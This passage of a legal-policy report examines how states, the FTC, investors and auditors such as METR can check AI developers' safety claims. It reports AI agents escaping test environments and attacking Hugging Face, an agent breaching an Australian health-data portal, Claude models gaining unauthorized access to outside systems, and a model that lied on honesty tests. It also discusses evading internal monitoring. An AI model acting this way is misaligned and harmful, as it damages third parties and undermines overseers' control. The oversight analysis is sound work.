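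The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had apparently announced no action over the model. The allegation remains unresolved, and nobody knows how a court would read an ambiguous framework.

Gallagher describes two other cases that would depend less on interpretation. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored more than twice as high on a reasoning test as an earlier Gemini model. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released a new model with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already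 been running on that model. If so, the report was a week late, since SB 53 requires it by the day of release. Google's records would show whether users were getting the new model that week.

In the other case, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Although the limit was a clear number, the company could still dispute which models it covered.

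### After the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to a more serious version of the same dispute. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The models had also worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily rely on its February argument about long periods of independent work.

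OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. The Midas Project's founder thought they had, on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One part of the definition refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited were severe enough.

It was also unclear which document SB 53 applied to. In February, Nolan reported that OpenAI's safety commitments were legally binding in California, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. By then OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic had also separated its legal document from its voluntary policy. Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

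A state could argue that voluntary policies count as frameworks under SB 53. The law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies seem to fit that definition. Even if a court disagreed, a false statement about a voluntary policy could still be a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. But a developer that broke a promise in its voluntary policy without making a false statement about it might not violate SB 53 at all.

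It is also unclear whether the law's reporting rules cover the attack. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The models escaped their test environment, but a state would have to show that they deceived OpenAI to do it.

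In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. The head of another AI company said that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Mandatory monitoring would help with enforcement because developers would have records of what their models did during tests.

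California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November, four months after the attack (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). This was far faster than New Mexico's first case against Meta. California did not have to create test accounts or wait for a leak because OpenAI had already disclosed the attack.

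The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

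This is one of the strongest deception claims so far against a developer over severe risks, because OpenAI's own account of the attack is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. But "strict control" and "constant oversight" come from the state's summary of what OpenAI said, and a court will want the company's exact words. The claim is much weaker if OpenAI wrote only that it monitors its tests.

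The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could still use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. The maximum penalty per violation is $2,500 under the unfair competition law and $1 million under SB 53, but a court may count many more violations under the former. It would take 400 to match the maximum fine for one SB 53 violation.

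These state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Gallagher notes that the recommendations did not include a federal duty to publish a safety framework. If Congress followed them, deception cases would again depend largely on the general law and on whatever developers chose to publish.

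### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating AI developers and has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Much of what the public knows about the subpoenas' contents comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Axios, and Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) distinguishes that person's account from what the FTC has confirmed. The person said the agency asked for documents about privacy policies, security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and planned to send demands to other AI organizations and make top executives testify.

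On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC has not said which public claims it is examining. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it is considering a deception case, since it would not need advertisements to show that a model had escaped from a test. It could target claims that a product is safe, that a company tests its models thoroughly, or that it keeps them under control during tests. The request for privacy policies suggests a more familiar type of case. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems and copied people's data, the FTC might find it easier to base a case on the developer's promises about handling data than on its safety framework.

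A case about control during testing would raise the materiality problem again, since few customers chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI isolates its experiments. The FTC could rely on its presumption that express safety claims are material, but it would have a stronger case if businesses had relied on the same assurances when giving a developer's agents access to their systems.

If the FTC wins or settles, the likely result is an order, with fines only for later violations.

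In July 2026 the FTC separately proposed a statement on developers that "steer" their models' outputs, and critics asked which representation a deception case against them would rest on. If a developer advertises its chatbot as neutral and secretly trains it to favor one side, the false claim is obvious. If the developer has said nothing about neutrality, the FTC would have to show that users reasonably assumed it, and different users probably assume different things.

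Safeguards make the problem harder because they also steer a chatbot's answers. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent gives a less complete answer than it could. A developer that openly describes its refusals faces little risk under deception law, but one that keeps them secret to make them harder to evade might have to choose between candor and security.

### Investors

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so shareholders can also sue over the company's safety claims, mainly under two federal laws. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue if the company's registration statement contained a false or misleading statement of material fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under a 1934 law, also lets investors sue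 over other public statements, such as a blog post or an interview. In those cases, they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

In these cases a statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. This test suits frontier safety claims much better than the consumer test does. A subscriber may not care whether a developer completed its tests for severe risks, but an investor has reason to care because a failure could lead to lawsuits, delays or government restrictions.

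The sums can also be far larger. Suppose a developer falsely claims to have completed a set of tests, and the claim raises its share price by $2. If investors buy 200 million shares at the inflated price and still hold them when the truth emerges and the price falls by $2, they lose $400 million, which is 400 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

However, courts often dismiss investors' suits over general statements about safety, ethics or compliance as puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit over the insurer Cigna's statements about its commitment to following regulations, because it considered them too generic. A suit over "We take safety seriously" would probably fail for the same reason. Anthropic describes its safety roadmap as goals rather than hard commitments, which also makes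 it difficult for investors to claim that they relied on the company to meet them. They could more easily sue over a report that the company had already met a particular goal, because that is a statement of fact.

Warnings can also mislead investors. In 2023, a federal appeals court in California let investors pursue claims that Facebook had described misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it already knew Cambridge Analytica had misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it. A developer would face the same argument if it warned investors that its models could escape from a test when it knew one already had. The long list of risks in Anthropic's October 2026 filing protects the company only if it disclosed how any of those risks had already materialized.

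The law also protects many predictions that come with meaningful warnings, but this protection does not cover statements in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore has less protection for predictions in its offering documents than for those in later reports.

Shareholder suits are an imperfect substitute for public enforcement. Any settlement goes to investors, not to people whom an unsafe model has harmed, and those same investors partly own the company that pays it. Private investors must also show that they lost money, which the SEC does not have to do. If a developer skipped a promised test and investors welcomed the earlier release, the share price might never fall, and shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

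## Whether outsiders can check an AI developer's safeguards

A state or a shareholder can sue over a false claim about a safeguard only after somebody discovers it is false. Investigators of social media companies relied on decoy accounts, insiders and court-ordered documents. How well those methods work on an AI developer depends mostly on who has access to the safeguard.

### Who can test which safeguards

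| Who can test it | Safeguards | Closest method in the child safety cases | Does the method carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | Refusals, age checks, settings for teenagers | Test accounts | Yes, and it can now measure failure rates |
| A researcher with special access | Tests for dangerous capabilities, behavior with safeguards off | Automated tests of apps | Partly, because the developer has to agree |
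| Only the developer | Internal use of models, security, monitoring | Insiders, leaks and court-ordered documents | Yes, but slowly |

Test accounts work better on a chatbot than they did on Facebook. New Mexico's investigators had to wait for strangers to write to their invented 13-year-old, and they could not say how often an ordinary child would have the same experience. An investigator testing a chatbot can send the same message a thousand times and count the bad answers. The test doesn't require a photo of a real child, and there is no dispute about who started the conversation. The tester has to choose the messages fairly, and also has to record the date and the model because the developer may replace the model a week later.

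Some refusals are harder to test because few people can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons. If it also affected ordinary accounts, an outsider asking the right questions might have found it much sooner, but would have needed to know a good deal about weapons.

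Researchers logged what children's apps sent to advertisers without needing anyone's permission. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually require the AI developer's help, because the tester may need an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off. The developer can refuse access or choose a tester it likes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had this kind of access when it tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

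That is a rate of 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The model was tested without its normal safeguards, so the result would not disprove a claim about the version customers use. The test also caused some of the harm that such testing is meant to prevent, and AISI no longer gives models internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests.

The third group is the hardest to check. Outsiders can't tell from using a model whether its developer monitors its own AI agents or how well it protects its models from theft. A regulator would need an insider like Béjar, or a court order. Leaks are also riskier here than they were at Facebook, because a document describing a security flaw could help someone steal a model, whereas publishing a slide about teenagers' sleep endangers nobody.

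A developer can make such a safeguard testable by giving outsiders access, which lets them find flaws that a customer could not. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported that a trial attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring had revealed several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

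### Scores for kept promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies' public conduct against the commitments the White House began announcing in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%. Apple, which was not among the first seven signers, came last with 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, belonged to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

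OpenAI's 83% is a score on a rubric that the researchers applied to public information, so it partly measures how much the company publishes and doesn't show that OpenAI kept 83% of its promises. A company that tests every model but publishes nothing about it could score lower than one that describes its tests on a web page but skips half of them. The study describes what companies have done to fulfill their commitments as "highly uncertain".

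A low score is therefore poor evidence of deception, though a regulator could use it to decide which documents to ask for. The study also found that much of the wording was too vague to establish what would satisfy a commitment, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or inform the public.

Better monitoring would not solve the problem of vague claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or falsified. Companies report how a model behaves on tests, but training may have taught the model to do well on those tests.

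One of the main claims in the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". No single test could prove that false, and neither could a catastrophe, because one could happen even if its prevention was somewhat likely. Outsiders can only judge whether the evidence for the claim is good enough, as METR has tried to do.

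### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 covers February to July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed the report's section on this risk in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

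The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

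That last finding is the most useful one for a regulator. The law of deception covers a company that leaves out a qualification its message needs, and here an outsider compared the public message with the private one and found the private one less reassuring. This does not show that Anthropic deceived anyone. A company may have good reasons to withhold examples of how its monitoring fails, since a badly behaved model or a hacker could exploit them. But it could tell readers, without describing the examples, that they make the monitoring look worse.

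The October review had other limits. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the report, and they describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They had no staff inside the company and, like PwC at Facebook, relied on what management had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says that it did not change any conclusions in response to the company's comments. Unlike PwC, the reviewers told the public that the evidence was inadequate.

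METR had done something similar in May with Anthropic's previous report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a model automating research and development was very low but found that the report did not support this conclusion. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. The miscounted answer was a small mistake, but an assessor who only confirmed that the company had conducted a survey would have missed it.

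METR's fullest check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November 2026. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a developer whose models help to build better models could lose control of the process. Anthropic gave the evaluators its private risk report and extensive other internal data. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

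The dispute over that threshold resembles an ordinary dispute over a misleading claim. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

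Anthropic could defend the public sentence. Its central estimate was 1.97, below the threshold of two, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect such a statement. But readers of a flat "not yet" would hardly guess that the estimate was so close to the threshold, or that the company thought it plausible that the threshold had been reached. Nobody outside Anthropic could have questioned the statement on these grounds without seeing the private version.

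Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is considerably better than the blacked-out pages in Facebook's assessments because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, although they still have to trust METR's account of what it shows.

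Developers may redact more when reviewers get deeper access. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, whose writers had seen one document, and cut a great deal in November, when METR had seen much more. The difference in subject may also explain this, since competitors would presumably rather learn how fast Anthropic's research is going than how it monitors its agents. In an earlier trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

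### How independent METR is

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The company has since given six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

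Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

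The point about authority seems the most serious. Anthropic can dismiss METR after a bad report, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are a fair worry too, but METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests it does not go easy on the company. Readers cannot be sure how METR would behave if it believed the risk was high and Anthropic wanted to release a model anyway, because that has not happened in public.

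Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR does depend on AI companies, which, according to its website, provide it with access and with tokens, the units in which companies measure use of a model. A company can therefore influence an assessor by means other than money, since an assessor that lost access to a leading developer's models would have much less to assess.

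### What developers disclose themselves

Much of what the public knows about failed safeguards inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access.

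That search missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found more tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. The episode suggests that an outside check can help before the outsider has read anything, because the company has to collect its records.

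Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic's search found all four known incidents. That makes it unlikely that the search misses half or more of all incidents, but it is consistent with a search that misses one in five. A search with an even chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that caught 80% of incidents would find all four about 41% of the time. These estimates apply to unknown incidents only if those are as easy to recognize as the known ones. Claude reviewed the behavior of Claude models, so the results would omit any kind of misbehavior that the reviewer tends to excuse.

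No social media company in the child safety cases published anything comparable, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that its first search was incomplete. An AI developer may also keep full transcripts of what its agents did, which could matter in court, whereas New Mexico had to reconstruct what Meta knew from presentations and chats. A state that doubted a developer's count could ask a judge to order a new search with different software.

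Self-disclosure is a weak check because the company controls the timing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government site for health data, and opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI took months to tell the Australian government, which revealed the breach in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

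Some of the delay may not have been OpenAI's fault. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays in Canberra too. But the victim could not begin to check its systems until it knew something had happened, and the public could not compare the breach with OpenAI's assurances about its tests.

The delay was still far shorter than the years Meta kept its internal research private. Self-disclosure can be the fastest way to reveal a failure, but it is the least dependable because a company that admits an incident may be giving a regulator evidence for a lawsuit, as OpenAI did when it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. METR's reviews are slower and narrower, but they can show that a reassuring conclusion rests on weak evidence even when there is no incident to disclose.

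### The auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by the same date each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

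Each company hires its own auditor. The deadlines do not specify what the auditor may see, when the auditor must finish, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The only apparent reader is the board committee. Oddly, a company must hire an auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. If the company writes those standards itself, the audit could become another assessment of management's own assertions, like the ones at Facebook and Google.

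The accord is voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". But the companies made their promises in public with definite dates, so they are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. On 1 January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. A company that claimed to have an independent auditor when it had none would be making a false statement of fact, but one that hired a friendly firm and gave it little to do would have kept its promise.

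Some companies may meet the deadline with arrangements they already have. When Anthropic announced METR's access, it noted that signers had pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators". Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would be especially useful to a regulator, which could ask a second auditor to run them.

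The government has a system for vetting models before release, but that system will not help the public check a developer's claims. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House planned to share the system's details only with selected companies. If a developer advertises that its model passed the government's review, customers cannot find out what the review required.

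### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Levi and colleagues write that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor cannot have any other financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious kind of influence, but an auditor may still be swayed by the hope of being hired again next year.

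The rules on access are stronger. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor could therefore compare what the developer tells the public with what it has written privately, as METR did at Anthropic. But the developer can impose security and confidentiality rules, and the two sides may disagree over what is "reasonably necessary".

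The auditor's report has more readers than any FTC assessment of Facebook had. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the attorney general receives only the redacted version, the state may have to demand the full report before it can judge whether a claim was false.

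| | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord | Auditors in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Anthropic | Each company | Each developer, under independence rules |
| What they see | Much of what employees see | Not set by the deadlines | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions |
| Who reads the result | The public, after redactions | A board committee; no other reader set | State agency, attorney general and, after redactions, the public |
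| Can the company do without them? | Yes | Yes, since the accord is voluntary | No |

Lawyers describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations, which would include its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of the Act's framework requirements. Under the broader reading, an auditor would have to compare the developer's blog posts and interviews with its records. Under the narrower one, an auditor could leave an executive's false reassurance unexamined as long as the company followed its own framework.

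According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must also decide whether the developer "substantially complied". A developer that kept 49 promises and broke one might well pass, even if the broken promise was the one that mattered to the public.

Another law firm, Cooley (2026), compares the requirement with outside audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's design code for children's services. Auditors of children's services may therefore have useful experience by 2028, though checking whether an app hides a teenager's profile is much simpler than checking whether a model could evade its developer's control. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the expertise it needs. METR's difficulty interpreting what it saw at Anthropic suggests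 that the work will be hard even for auditors with excellent access. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it.
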